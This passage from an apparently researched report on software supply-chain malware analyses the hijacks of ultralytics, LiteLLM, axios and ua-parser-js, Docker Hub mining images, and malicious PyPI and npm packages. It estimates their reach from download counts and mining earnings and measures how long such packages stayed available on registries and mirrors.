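The project removed the first malicious release, 8.3.41, the next morning. Three and a half hours later its founder, Glenn Jocher, started a new release, which also contained the miner, presumably because the cache was still contaminated. Two clean releases followed. On December 7 the attacker returned with an API token, a key that lets a program publish without a password. PyPI thinks the token may have been left over from before the project switched to a safer publishing method. Nobody had revoked it, so the attacker could upload two more releases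 directly.

Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, examined the code in all four. Only three carried a miner.

| Release | Online (UTC) | Exposure time | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | December 4, 20:51, to December 5, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | Mined on Linux and macOS |
| 8.3.42 | December 5, 12:47 to 13:47 | 1 h | Mined on Linux and macOS |
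| 8.3.45 | December 7, 01:41 to 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | Sent out environment variables and a list of files |
| 8.3.46 | December 7, 02:27 to 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | Mined on Linux |

At least one malicious release was online for a total of almost 22 hours over three days. In the first two releases, the miner started when a program created an image recognition model. In release 8.3.46, it started as soon as a program imported the library.

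The first sign of trouble came less than three hours after the first release, when a user of Google Colab, a service for running Python on Google's computers, complained that Google had blocked their account for mining. The project's maintainers heard nothing for almost nine hours. Then one user reported that the package on PyPI did not match the source code, and another that a processor was running at 100%. In the second attack, a security researcher, Adnan Khan, announced at 04:00 on December 7 that both new releases were malicious. They stayed up for another six hours, which was longer than it had taken to discover the attack.

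*Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that William Woodruff, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, which helped build PyPI's provenance system, called the project "very lucky" that the attacker had only installed a miner. That slightly understates the attack, because release 8.3.45 also sent the attacker environment variables, which are settings that a system passes to its programs. On build machines, these often include passwords and keys. Schulz and colleagues think the attacker used this release to find out what kinds of machines were installing the library before choosing where to mine. They don't report what the attacker did with any keys among the data.

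### What an attacker needs, and who gets the code

A lookalike package requires only a free account and something to imitate, but a hijack requires access to a project that people already trust. Attackers get that access in different ways. Salman's account may have lacked two-factor authentication. In September 2025, the npm developer Josh Junon lost his account after falling for an email that looked like a genuine request to reset his two-factor authentication, according to fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* (2025). At ultralytics, the attacker published the first malicious releases through a badly configured build job. If the forum offer was for ua-parser-js, this kind of access was priced at $20,000. A buyer might well have added a password stealer to the miner to earn that back.

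Lookalike packages reach people who install them by mistake or find them while looking for something like a development version. A hijacked release also reaches people who keep installing the same package as before. In March 2026, attackers hijacked LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI language models. PyPI (2026) estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs did not ask for a fixed version and fetched the latest one each time.

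Many of those installs happen on unattended machines. Ultralytics 8.3.45 sent data to a free web service, where Schulz and colleagues could read the requests. The service kept only the first 100 requests for each operating system. The first arrived 51 seconds after the package upload, and the Linux quota was full 43 seconds later. Of the 196 saved requests, 94 came from GitHub Actions jobs and 91 from other containers. These don't represent 196 victims, because each import sent two requests, the requests came from no more than 34 internet addresses, and some of the containers may have belonged to companies that scan every new release. But the requests suggest that automated systems were the first to run the code, well before most developers could have read a warning.

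Popularity also makes a hijack easier to spot. Users reported the hijack of Salman's ua-parser-js within hours, while sympy-dev lasted about six days. But Sonatype's scanner caught klow within a day, even though the package had only four downloads.

Only some of the clues depended on mining. At ultralytics, mining led to the blocked Colab account and the busy processor, but the mismatch between the package and its source code would have shown up whatever the attacker had added. The spam in Salman's inbox had nothing to do with the miner. Quieter malware would have avoided only some of these alarms.

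### Mining or stealing credentials

Malicious packages now steal data far more often than they mine. One reason is that a package may be installed on a temporary machine for a build job that lasts only a few minutes, and a miner stops when the job ends. A password or key copied from that machine keeps working until someone revokes it. Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at Sonatype, explains in the company's *Open Source Malware Index Q2 2025* (2025) that developers keep secrets and keys in predictable places, so an automated attack can find them. The keys can then open cloud accounts, databases and internal systems. Stealing them also takes seconds and doesn't slow the machine down, whereas a miner has to run for a long time to earn much.

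Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Surges 140% in Q3* (2025) claims that miners were "once a dominant category" and have declined because attackers no longer find them worthwhile. Its figures support only part of this claim. The last column of the table below shows each quarter's total multiplied by the miners' share.

| Quarter | Malicious packages | Data theft | Miners | Number of miners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
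| Q4 2024 | Not given | 26% | 3.5% | Not known |
| Q1 2025 | 17,954 | 56% | 7% | About 1,260 |
| Q2 2025 | 16,279 | 55% | 5% | About 810 |
| Q3 2025 | 34,319 | 37% | 4% | About 1,370 |

Data theft was much more common than mining in every quarter. The miners' share doubled between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, as Sonatype's *Nearly 18,000 New Malicious Packages Discovered in Q1* (2025) noted, and then fell back to roughly its earlier level. The number of miners was slightly higher in the third quarter of 2025 than in the first, but their share fell because the total nearly doubled. Sonatype's figures also vary between releases. For example, the third-quarter report gives the previous quarter's share as 6% instead of 5%.

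It also isn't clear when miners would have been dominant. Financial gain of any kind was the main purpose of only 3% of the packages in Ohm and colleagues' collection, which covers 2015 to 2019. That collection is small, but it doesn't suggest that attackers switched from mining to theft. Sonatype's *Malware Targeting Developers Reaches 845K Packages* (2025) says only that the fall in the second quarter "may reflect" a change in what attackers want.

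"Data theft" is also a broader category than credential theft. It made up 55% of the packages in the second quarter of 2025, or about 8,950. Sonatype describes just over 4,400 packages, about 27% of the total, as designed specifically to steal secrets, personal information or login details. That is still more than five times the miners' share.

On the other hand, the miners' share may be too low if a database gives each package only one category, since a package that fetches a miner could easily count as a dropper. Droppers made up nearly 38% of the packages in the third quarter of 2025, and some may have fetched a miner, as sympy-dev, aiihttp and pyqt6darktheme did.

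The 2026 data are less useful for tracking miners because Sonatype stopped reporting them separately. Sonatype (2026) reported that 19% of the malicious packages in the first quarter stole secrets, 22% collected information about the machine and 16% prepared it for further payloads. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026) counted 2,155 packages on PyPI that stole secrets and 3,286 "potentially unwanted applications". Sophos's software classifies the miner XMRig as a potentially unwanted application, so Sonatype's figure may include miners, but the index doesn't break it down.

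The security company ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 malicious packages in all of 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Sonatype counted 34,319 in one quarter. More than 1,000 of ReversingLabs' packages came from a single campaign, Shai-Hulud, which stole credentials and used them to spread. One campaign of that size can change the share of every other category, so a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence of what most attackers prefer.

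Docker Hub looks quite different, with miners the largest group in Sysdig's scan. Containers often run on servers for weeks or months, which suits mining. The difference between the registries may therefore be due more to where the code runs than to change over time.

Some attackers now use stolen credentials to publish more malicious packages. Sonatype describes CanisterSprawl, an npm campaign from the second quarter of 2026 that stole publishing keys from developers' machines and used them to release infected versions of the developers' own packages. *The many failures leading to the LiteLLM compromise* (Corbet, 2026) describes how the LiteLLM hijack began in a similar way, with the compromise of the Trivy security scanner. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM release 2 hours and 32 minutes after its upload. A miner would have earned very little on each machine in that time, but the release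 carried malware that steals information, and any keys it sent out before the block would have worked until their owners replaced them.

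## How many machines a pull or download count stands for

Reports on mining images often lead with the pull count, and some treat every pull as an infected machine. The 17 images from docker123321 had 5 million pulls, but Threatpost noted that the researchers could not say how often anyone had run them. Mining pool payouts are a separate record of how much work the machines did, and they suggest that hundreds or a few thousand machines were mining at a time.

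### What raises a count

npm counts every package file it delivers successfully. According to npm's *numeric precision matters*, this includes deliveries to build servers, to mirrors and to robots that download every package for analysis. Dozens of outside servers copy each new package as soon as it appears. A package that no developer has ever installed can therefore have dozens of downloads on its first day, so the 112 downloads of okhsa and the 65 of klown may include few victims or none.

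For popular packages, build servers matter more. A build job that starts on a fresh temporary machine has no saved copies, so it downloads everything again. Sonatype's *What Can We Learn From 200 Billion JavaScript Downloads* quotes npm's Laurie Voss, who calculated that npm's roughly 12 million users installed an average of 1,000 packages each in a week. Voss wrote that most people installed very few, while some build machines installed tens or hundreds of thousands.

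Docker Hub's traffic is just as uneven. When Docker introduced download limits in 2020, it reported that 1% of anonymous users made about 30% of all downloads. The registry handled 13.6 billion pulls a month from about 2 million internet addresses a day, or more than 200 pulls per address per day. Docker also found customers with runaway processes that downloaded something every three seconds. One such process could have produced docker123321's 5 million pulls in less than six months. Docker now allows users who aren't logged in 100 pulls per address every six hours, but docker123321 and azurenql were active before the limits.

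Attackers' own scripts add more pulls. The attack on Sysdig's honeypot tried to start the same image about 2,000 times on one server. The worm Graboid used two images with a combined total of more than 16,500 pulls, but Unit 42's *Graboid* shows that the worm's target list held only 2,034 servers, or about one for every eight pulls. Unit 42 wrote that the worm had spread to more than 2,000 servers, but that figure is the length of the list. In its own simulation, Unit 42 assumed that 30% of the targets would fail, which left 1,400 infected servers, with about 900 mining at any moment.

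Even 1,400 infected servers may be too high a count. The worm's image had about 10,000 pulls. Each infected server tried to install the worm on another server every 100 seconds, so 1,400 servers would have made 10,000 attempts in about 12 minutes. Either the worm reached fewer servers or most attempts didn't register as pulls, perhaps because the target already had the image.

### What keeps machines out of the count

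A registry's download count misses some installations. Someone who reinstalls a package nearly always gets it from their own computer's cache, according to npm, and build servers that keep their files do the same. A company can also run a shared repository that downloads a package once and serves it to the whole team. Installations from mirrors aren't counted either.

Counting internet addresses instead of downloads doesn't solve this. In a post about its user numbers, npm reported 3.1 million addresses in one month. Some belonged to build servers, and others were each shared by thousands of people at a company or university.

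The pulls for one mining operation can be split across several images. The account behind Graboid's miner published the identical miner as both "nginx" and "mysql", so the pull count for one leaves out machines that ran only the other. One of docker123321's images started five containers from another account's image, and any pulls for those would be counted under that account.

For Docker Hub miners, the undercounting is probably smaller than the overcounting. A server that an intruder has just entered usually won't have the attacker's image, so the server has to request it at least once. The pull count is therefore closer to a maximum than to an estimate of how many machines ran the image, unless the server uses a mirror or the attacker has copied the image elsewhere.

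### Earnings per pull

Dividing a campaign's known earnings by its pulls shows how little mining there was per pull.

| Images | Pulls | Known or estimated earnings | Earnings per pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| docker123321 (17) | 5 million | 544.74 Monero ($89,000) | 1.8 cents |
| azurenql (6) | 3.37 million | 525.38 Monero ($36,000) | 1.1 cents |
| Unit 42's search (30) | 20 million | $200,000 | 1 cent |
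| Morag's AI-themed group (10) | 31,462 | 35 to 40 Monero ($5,200 to $6,300) | 17 to 20 cents |

For azurenql, the table uses the sum of the individual images' counts. Using the total of two million from Unit 42's summary instead would give 1.8 cents, the same as for docker123321.

The first three results are close together, but they aren't independent. Half of the 30 images belong to the azurenql campaign, so the $200,000 may include some of the same coins. Monero was also priced at about $164 for docker123321's coins and $69 for azurenql's. Azurenql earned about 40% more coins per pull than docker123321.

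### From coins to machines

A miner's income depends on its share of the network's computing power, which miners measure in hashes per second. A hash is one try at the calculation. If the whole network makes N hashes per second and pays out R coins a day, a machine that makes h hashes per second earns h × R / N coins a day on average. The average number of machines mining at once is then:

machines = total coins ÷ (coins per machine per day × days)

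*Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for the Monero network during docker123321's last months. The paper is about Coinhive, a service that mined Monero in website visitors' browsers. That spring, the network computed about 462 million hashes per second and completed 720 blocks, or batches of payments, a day. Coinhive's income implies about 4.5 Monero per block, so the network paid out about 3,240 Monero a day. The researchers also ran Monero's calculation on a "capable server machine", which computed 61.5 million hashes in just under two days, or about 356 per second.

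At that speed, a server would have earned 0.0025 Monero a day. The oldest docker123321 image was online for 289 days, and earning 544.74 Monero in that time would have taken about 750 such servers mining around the clock.

The result depends heavily on the figures used for the network's total hash rate and each machine's speed. In September 2017, Coinhive said that its 13.5 million hashes per second were 5% of the Monero network, which implies a total of 270 million. *Monero Hashrate*, an undated personal web page and so a weak source, gives about 1 billion for early 2018. Machines also differ in speed. Rüth and colleagues assumed 20 to 100 hashes per second for a visitor's browser, and the 20 came from a 2013 laptop.

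| Speed of each machine | Network at 270 million | Network at 462 million | Network at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 356 hashes per second | 440 machines | 750 | 1,600 |
| 100 hashes per second | 1,600 | 2,700 | 5,800 |
| 20 hashes per second | 7,900 | 13,400 | 29,000 |

The attackers targeted servers and didn't mine in browsers, so the bottom row is unlikely. Small rented servers might belong in the middle row. A reasonable range is about 400 to 6,000 machines. All the figures rise by about 40% if the wallet started collecting only in October 2017, when the image that led Kromtech to it appeared. But Monero paid more per block in 2017 than in 2018, which lowers them.

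The same numbers give about one hour of server mining per pull, however long the campaign lasted. That could mean 5 million servers that each mined for an hour, or 750 servers that each pulled an image 23 times a day. The second is much more likely because the attackers used scheduled tasks to keep their miners running. The script that attacked Sysdig's honeypot retried every five minutes, which would be 288 pulls a day. Some pulls involved no mining, because eight of the 17 images only gave the attacker remote control.

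More machines may have mined over the whole campaign than at any one time. If each server had mined for a week before its owner noticed, keeping 750 servers mining for 289 days would have taken about 31,000 servers, still only 0.6% of the pull count. The number would also be higher if the miners ran only part of the time. Graboid's miners ran about 65% of the time in Unit 42's simulation, and some miners run only when the machine is otherwise idle.

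Monero changed its mining calculation in late 2019, so later campaigns need different numbers. Within a week of the change, the network went from 309 million to 952 million hashes per second, according to FXStreet's *Monero (XMR) hash rate jumped by nearly 200% in seven days*. *monero cpu benchmarks*, from the same personal site as *Monero Hashrate*, lists about 10,000 hashes per second for a 22-core server processor. The reward per block was between the 4.3 Monero of mid-2018 and today's 0.6. If azurenql's wallet earned its coins over the seven months or so from October 2019, they correspond to an average of 80 to 550 such servers, or several times as many small ones. Unit 42 didn't say when the wallet's earnings began, and an earlier start would lower the average.

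At today's reward and a network rate of 2.5 billion hashes per second, the ten AI-themed images that Morag found correspond to an estimated 170 to 190 servers of the same kind. These images had about 1/160 as many pulls as docker123321's but apparently about a quarter as many machines. This rough comparison suggests that the number of machines doesn't rise in proportion to the pull count.

### Why a wallet shows only part of the earnings

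Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, made the largest attempt to count criminal mining income. They collected about 4.5 million malware samples, identified 1.2 million malicious miners, extracted the wallet addresses and looked up how much public pools had paid to each wallet. They linked 4.37% of all Monero in circulation, worth nearly $58 million, to these wallets.

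The true total is higher, because many earnings never appear in such records. An operator can put a proxy between the infected machines and the pool. The proxy collects the machines' work and passes it on under its own login, so the malware may contain only the proxy's address. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil also found criminals offering private pools, whose payouts outsiders can't look up. Forum users recommended using fewer than 2,000 machines to avoid a ban from a pool, and adding a proxy for anything bigger. The largest operations are therefore the most likely to be missing from the records. An operator can also use several wallets, and researchers may find only one of them.

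A known wallet gives a lower bound on what its owner earned, but not on what a set of images earned, because some of the coins may come from other attacks. Threatpost reported that Fortinet had traced docker123321's containers to one attacker through a shared wallet. This makes it less likely that most of the images paid into undiscovered wallets.

Even allowing for hidden wallets, 5 million servers could not have been mining at once. At 356 hashes per second each, they would have had almost four times the computing power of the entire Monero network.

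### Estimating the reach of the ua-parser-js hijack

The ua-parser-js attacker also installed a miner, but nobody has published that wallet's earnings. The usual estimate uses the package's popularity instead. It had about 8 million downloads a week, a week has 168 hours, and the malicious versions were online for about four, so:

8,000,000 × 4 ÷ 168 ≈ 190,000 downloads

The package's developer, Faisal Salman, made much the same calculation when he gave journalists a "guesstimate" of 188,000 in an article carried by Node Weekly.

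Above all, this assumes that every download during those hours took one of the three new versions. The 8 million include downloads of every older version, and projects with a lockfile would have kept requesting the version they already used. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs took the newest version. At the same share, 76,000 to 95,000 of the ua-parser-js downloads would have been malicious, but LiteLLM is a Python package and its users may behave differently.

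The calculation also spreads the downloads evenly over the week, but the attack took place on a Friday, during the afternoon in Europe and the morning in the eastern United States, when more developers than usual are at work. Nobody had the new versions in a cache yet, so machines that would normally have reused a saved copy had to download one. Both effects could raise the number.

Downloads can outnumber infected machines, because one build server may account for many downloads and the code did nothing on macOS or on Linux machines in four countries. The number of infected machines could easily be well below 100,000, but no published count confirms this.

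### What Wiz observed after the axios hijack

For a more recent hijack, download counts can be compared with direct observation. Axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send web requests, has about 100 million downloads a week. On March 31, 2026, an attacker who had taken over its main developer's accounts published two malicious versions. They were online for 2 hours 53 minutes and 2 hours 15 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* (2026).

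Both versions listed a new dependency, which the attacker had published the day before as a copy of a well-known encryption library. Its install script downloaded a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The script then deleted itself and left a clean configuration file behind. The program contacted the attacker's server every 60 seconds for commands. It didn't mine cryptocurrency, but an attacker could have installed a miner the same way.

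The method used for ua-parser-js gives an estimate of about 1.7 million axios downloads while at least one malicious version was online. The cloud security company Wiz could instead look for signs of the malicious code among its customers. In *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Wiz reports that axios is present in about 80% of cloud and code environments and that the malicious code ran in "3% of affected environments".

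Wiz doesn't define "affected". If it means environments that contain axios, the code ran in 3% of 80%, or 2.4% of all environments. The news outlet Axios has no connection with the package. Its *North Korean hackers implicated in major supply chain attack* (2026) instead says that Wiz observed the malicious versions in roughly 3% of the environments it had scanned. On either reading, the attack reached about one in 30 of the environments that use the package. But if "affected" means environments that had downloaded a malicious version, the code ran in 3% of those, and the attack's overall reach is unknown.

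An environment may contain one server or thousands, and Wiz doesn't say how many machines ran the code. Wiz's customers also aren't a random sample of axios users.

The time of day probably limited the damage, since the versions were online from 00:21 to about 03:15 UTC, when it was night in Europe and evening in the eastern United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Code Reached 10% of Cloud Environments* reported that after the September 2025 hijack of Josh Junon's packages, Wiz found malicious code in 10% of cloud environments, although the versions had been online for only two hours. That attacker had infected several popular packages at once. The 10% also counts environments where the code was present, but the code could steal cryptocurrency only if a developer had built it into a website, because it was meant to work in visitors' browsers.

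## How long malicious images and packages stayed available

A registry can deal with every report within an hour and still offer a malicious package for years if nobody reports it. Exposure time runs from the upload until the registry stops people from installing the image or package. Handling time is the part of that period after the first report. The time before the first report depends on how soon a user or researcher notices something wrong.

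A registry can calculate handling times from its own records, and they show how quickly its staff respond. The exposure time has more effect on how many machines a package can reach. Researchers have often measured the time from upload to the first public warning instead, which only approximates the exposure time because registries may remove a package before or after that warning.

### Malicious packages from 2015 to 2019

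In the older studies, malicious uploads stayed available for months. For the 174 malicious packages that Ohm and colleagues collected, the mean time from upload to public warning was 209 days. The median was 67 days, and the maximum was 1,216 days, or about three years and four months.

The mean is three times the median because a package can go unnoticed for years, and these long cases pull up the mean. Half of the packages had a public warning within 67 days. For the overall mean to reach 209 days, the other half must have averaged at least 351.

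The package that lasted 1,216 days was rpc-websocket, an abandoned npm package that an attacker had taken over. Another package, jeilyfish, appeared on PyPI on December 11, 2018, and fetched a script that stole login and encryption keys from Windows machines. Nobody noticed it for almost a year. On November 29, 2019, python3-dateutil appeared, which contained no malicious code itself but listed jeilyfish as a dependency. PyPI deleted both on December 12, after jeilyfish had been available for 366 days and python3-dateutil for 13.

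As this case suggests, one discovery can expose several packages. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, 157 of the 174 packages belonged to 21 groups whose members shared malicious code or depended on one another. The averages therefore depend on far fewer than 174 separate discoveries.

For *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020) scanned more than a million packages on npm, PyPI and RubyGems. They found 339 malicious packages that nobody had reported and added 312 that others had already found. About 20% of these 651 packages had been available for more than 400 days. As of August 2019, none of the three registries claimed to scan or review packages for malware, and they relied on users and researchers to report it.

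Packages with more downloads tended to disappear sooner, and Duan and colleagues thought their larger user base might be the reason. They saw this pattern in a scatterplot, and the download totals they give for the most popular packages include harmless versions. The npm package event-stream, for example, had 190 million downloads, but only some were of the malicious version. The pattern may therefore mostly reflect a difference between hijacked packages, which already had many users, and new packages, which had few.

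### Packages that nobody has found

Any average of how long malicious packages stayed available leaves out the packages that nobody has discovered. If attackers upload 100 packages and researchers find 60 within a week, the average for the known packages will be a few days, even though the other 40 are still available.

Duan and colleagues' scan shows how large the missing part can be:

| Registry | Malicious packages already reported | New ones found by the scan |
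|---|---|---|
| npm | 230 | 41 |
| PyPI | 67 | 7 |
| RubyGems | 15 | 291 |

On RubyGems, the scan found about 19 times as many malicious packages as everyone else had reported. Yet Ohm and colleagues concluded that malicious packages tended to be detected sooner on RubyGems than on npm or PyPI. Detection on RubyGems may have looked faster only because people had found the obvious cases and missed the rest.

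Recent uploads distort the averages too. A package that appears two months before a study ends can enter the dataset only if someone finds it within those two months. The newest packages will therefore seem to have short exposure times even if detection hasn't improved.

An opposite bias probably makes the average exposure time look too long. Ohm and colleagues knew of 469 malicious packages but could obtain the code of only 174, often from mirrors and archives because the registries had already deleted it. A package that was online for only a few hours is less likely to leave a copy behind, so their collection may contain too many long-lived packages. The collection is still good evidence that malicious packages commonly stayed available for several months, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the average.

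### From upload to quarantine on PyPI

PyPI (2025) says it received more than 2,000 malware reports that year and handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24. The slowest took four days. These are handling times, so they can't be compared directly with the 209 days in the older collection.

The LiteLLM hijack of March 2026 shows how the handling time fits into the whole. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives the timing, and an earlier review by PyPI's safety and security engineer, Mike Fiedler, in *Safety & Security Engineer*, explains the process:

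1. The attacker uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM. They were available to users immediately.
2. After 1 hour and 19 minutes, PyPI received the first report. Any logged-in user can report a project through a button on the website, and trusted reporters can also send reports automatically. PyPI eventually received 13 reports about LiteLLM.
3. PyPI's administrators decide whether a report is correct. With LiteLLM, the number of reports sped this up.
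4. PyPI put the project in quarantine 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report. A quarantine stops people from installing a project in the normal way but doesn't delete anything, so administrators can reverse it if the report turns out to be wrong.
5. PyPI then worked with LiteLLM's maintainers to remove the malicious versions and replace their publishing keys.

Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times during those two and a half hours. If the downloads arrived at a steady rate, about 62,000 came before the first report. PyPI couldn't have prevented those even by acting the moment that report arrived.

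The same attack campaign reached telnyx, a library for a phone and messaging service. PyPI's system quarantined it without waiting for an administrator, because reports from trusted reporters carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine. The first report came after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes after that. This was slower than the response to LiteLLM, perhaps because the system had to wait for more reports.

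A few people submit most of the malware reports to PyPI. By the time of Fiedler's 2024 review, PyPI had received reports from 76 reporters, three of whom had submitted more than 200 each. PyPI also had no round-the-clock response team then, and one report over the July 4 holiday weekend waited just over four days. Fiedler's charts leave out nights and weekends, so they show how PyPI responds during working hours, but an attacker can choose to publish outside those hours.

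The charts are still useful because they include the time before each report. Fiedler saw the exposure time fall during 2024 from months and days to hours and minutes. Some of that fall may have come from clearing a backlog, since a new reporting system will first collect packages that have been available for a long time. The charts also include only packages that someone reported.

Longer exposure was still possible in January 2026, when the lookalike package sympy-dev stayed on PyPI for six or seven days. If PyPI handled the report within 24 hours, as it usually does, the package was available for at least five days before anyone reported it.

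PyPI has a growing number of projects to monitor. It gained more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, or about 360 a day, and was gaining 700 to 800 a day by the time of the LiteLLM incident.

After that incident, PyPI recommended a cooldown, a setting that makes an installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from the hijacked releases of LiteLLM, telnyx, ultralytics, ua-parser-js and axios, which were all removed within that time. It would have blocked sympy-dev for only the first half of its time on PyPI. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so PyPI suggests combining it with a tool that lets urgent updates through.

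### An npm campaign since 2023

In October 2026, the security company Checkmarx described a group of npm packages, part of a campaign called MALFEX, that had lasted much longer. Checkmarx traced twelve packages to one operator and considered eight of them malicious, according to Clubic's *MALFEX*. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) dates the start of the campaign to August 2023.

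The packages install programs that steal data from Windows machines or give the attacker remote control. The most successful is function-flag, which draws pictures out of text characters. Installing it runs an example drawing that also downloads and starts a hidden program. A second package, function-color, depends on function-flag. npm 12 blocks install scripts by default, which should prevent this attack for people who have upgraded.

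At Checkmarx's last check, npm still offered the malicious packages function-flag, function-color and cdn-img-fetch. The OSV database had no warning about the first two, and its warning about cdn-img-fetch covered only two of the four malicious versions. A security tool that relies on these warnings could therefore have approved all three packages. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) also reports that the warnings missed some of the packages.

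The campaign's age, more than three years, is an upper limit on how long any one package has been available. Clubic doesn't give the date when function-flag appeared, so that package could have been available for a much shorter time.

The operator's packages drew few downloads even though they stayed available for a long time. By October 1, 2026, the eight packages had been downloaded 40,767 times, and function-flag accounted for 37,419 of those downloads. That averages about 36 a day over the whole campaign, and some must have come from bots that copy or scan packages. LiteLLM's malicious versions reached the same total in less than an hour.

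Checkmarx may have been the first to report function-flag, but registries don't always remove packages quickly after a report. Duan and colleagues reported 41 packages to npm, which had removed 19 of them by the time the paper came out. PyPI had removed all seven packages they reported to it.

One of the npm packages still online, rsa-compat, had more than 100,000 downloads. It sent information about the user's system back to its publisher. npm was still investigating the package because it had no rule separating tracking users from stealing their data. In such a case, the handling time depends on deciding what counts as malicious, so faster detection wouldn't shorten it.

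### Copies that remain after removal

When a registry removes a package, it stops handing out new copies. It doesn't recall the copies that others already have.

Mirrors, which regularly copy new packages from the original registry, hold many malicious packages that the registry has deleted. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* that some common mirroring software can leave deleted packages in place. They searched 14 mirrors for 2,035 malicious PyPI packages. The mirror at Tsinghua University in China had 1,661 of them (82%), and Tencent's had 1,362 (67%). Aliyun, the mirror of Alibaba's cloud business, had only five, which suggests that a mirror can avoid the problem.

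The percentages for the worst mirrors are probably too high, because the researchers searched the Tsinghua, Tencent, Alibaba and Douban mirrors for the code of packages that PyPI had already deleted. A package that had survived on one of these mirrors was therefore more likely to enter the dataset.

A later study by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on six mirrors. The researchers used PyGuard, their own malware detector. The total matches the sum of the counts for the six mirrors, so a package on four mirrors probably counts four times:

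| Mirror | Malicious packages |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 1,225 |
| Douban | 1,219 |
| Tsinghua | 1,039 |
| BFSU | 1,034 |
| Huawei | 2 |
| Aliyun | 1 |

Tencent and Douban had almost the same number of leftover packages, and so did Tsinghua and BFSU. If the mirrors in each pair held mostly the same packages, the number of distinct packages is closer to 1,200 to 2,300 than to 4,500. Tsinghua and Tencent removed theirs after the researchers told them, which halved the total. The leftover packages on all six mirrors had more than 200,000 downloads, an average of about 44 per copy.

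A lookalike package left on a mirror after PyPI removes it is more dangerous than a hijacked release left there. Someone who misspells the name and installs from the mirror will still get the lookalike. With a hijacked package, the mirror normally also has a newer, clean version, which the installer will choose unless the project is pinned to the malicious one.

Downloads can also continue after researchers discover a malicious package. In a 2023 study, Guo and colleagues examined the download records of 861 such packages. For 622 of them (72%), more time passed between discovery and the last download than between release and discovery. The last downloads of libpeshka and djanga came 1,500 days after discovery. But a single download by a bot or a researcher can extend this period, so its length doesn't show that ordinary users kept installing the package. The number of downloads is more informative,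 and 31% of the packages were downloaded more than 100 times after discovery.

Some malicious packages remain available as copies inside other software. The shortest duration in Ohm and colleagues' collection was minus one day, because the developers of an npm package included a malicious release of eslint-scope and published their package the day after the problem became known. Container images also preserve copies of packages. In 2020, Prevasio found copies of flatmap-stream on Docker Hub, two years after the attack became public.

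Caches can do the same on a smaller scale, as the ultralytics build cache probably did. A company's shared repository may also keep serving a package it downloaded before the registry removed it.

Removal doesn't stop code that is already running. To look for such code, Duan and colleagues used an internet provider's records of how often its customers' machines looked up servers used by malicious packages. One of these packages, AndroidAudioRecorder, disappeared from its registry in December 2018, but machines were still looking up its server in September 2019, when the data end. Nobody had published a warning, so its victims may not have known about it. For rest-client, a popular Ruby package that attackers hijacked in August 2019, lookups fell to almost zero the month after its removal. Duan and colleagues could not inspect the machines, so some of the lookups may not have come from infections.

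### Reach and exposure time compared

The cases where both numbers are at least roughly known can be compared directly. The figures for axios and ua-parser-js are the earlier estimates, which are based on the packages' usual downloads and are probably too high.

| Case | Exposure time | Downloads or pulls |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM (hijacked, PyPI) | 2 h 32 min | More than 119,000 |
| axios (hijacked, npm) | About 3 h | About 1.7 million |
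| ua-parser-js (hijacked, npm) | About 4 h | About 190,000 |
| klow, okhsa and klown (new, npm) | Less than 1 to about 3 days | 181 |
| sympy-dev (lookalike, PyPI) | 6 to 7 days | More than 1,100 |
| function-flag (npm) | At most about 3 years, still available at last check | 37,419 |
| docker123321 (17 images, Docker Hub) | Up to 289 days | 5 million |
| azurenql (6 images, Docker Hub) | Up to about 8 months | 3.37 million |
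| Flare's older group (64 images, Docker Hub) | Apparently more than 4 years | 6.5 million |

No malicious package release with more than 100,000 downloads stayed available for a full day. The hijacked packages spread quickly because build servers and developers were already installing them, but those same users could notice problems and complain. The lookalikes stayed available longer but reached few people. At its early download rate, sympy-dev would have needed nearly two years to reach LiteLLM's total.

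Attackers can try to attract less attention by infecting an old version of a popular package, since fewer people install old versions. The rest-client attackers did this, but the malicious release was gone within the month.

One possible exception is a malicious PyPI package called request, one letter short of the very popular requests, which Guo and colleagues' 2023 study lists with 6,061,233 downloads before its discovery. Many of those downloads could have come from build jobs that repeated the same mistake every time they ran, in which case far fewer than six million machines installed it. Another possible exception is the disputed npm package rsa-compat, which had many downloads and stayed available for a long time because npm had not decided whether to treat it as malicious.

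The table has the same bias as the older averages. It would not include a malicious release that many people had installed but nobody had noticed. Such a case is less likely with popular packages, because they have more users and researchers who might spot a problem, but the known cases can't rule it out.

All three groups of images on Docker Hub stayed up for months or years despite millions of pulls, which looks like a clear exception. But many of those pulls probably came from intruders' scripts, which can keep requesting an image for as long as it is available, so the high counts may be a result of the long stay. Those pulls also don't draw the attention that a popular package gets, because the owner of a hacked server never chose the image and may not know where it came from.

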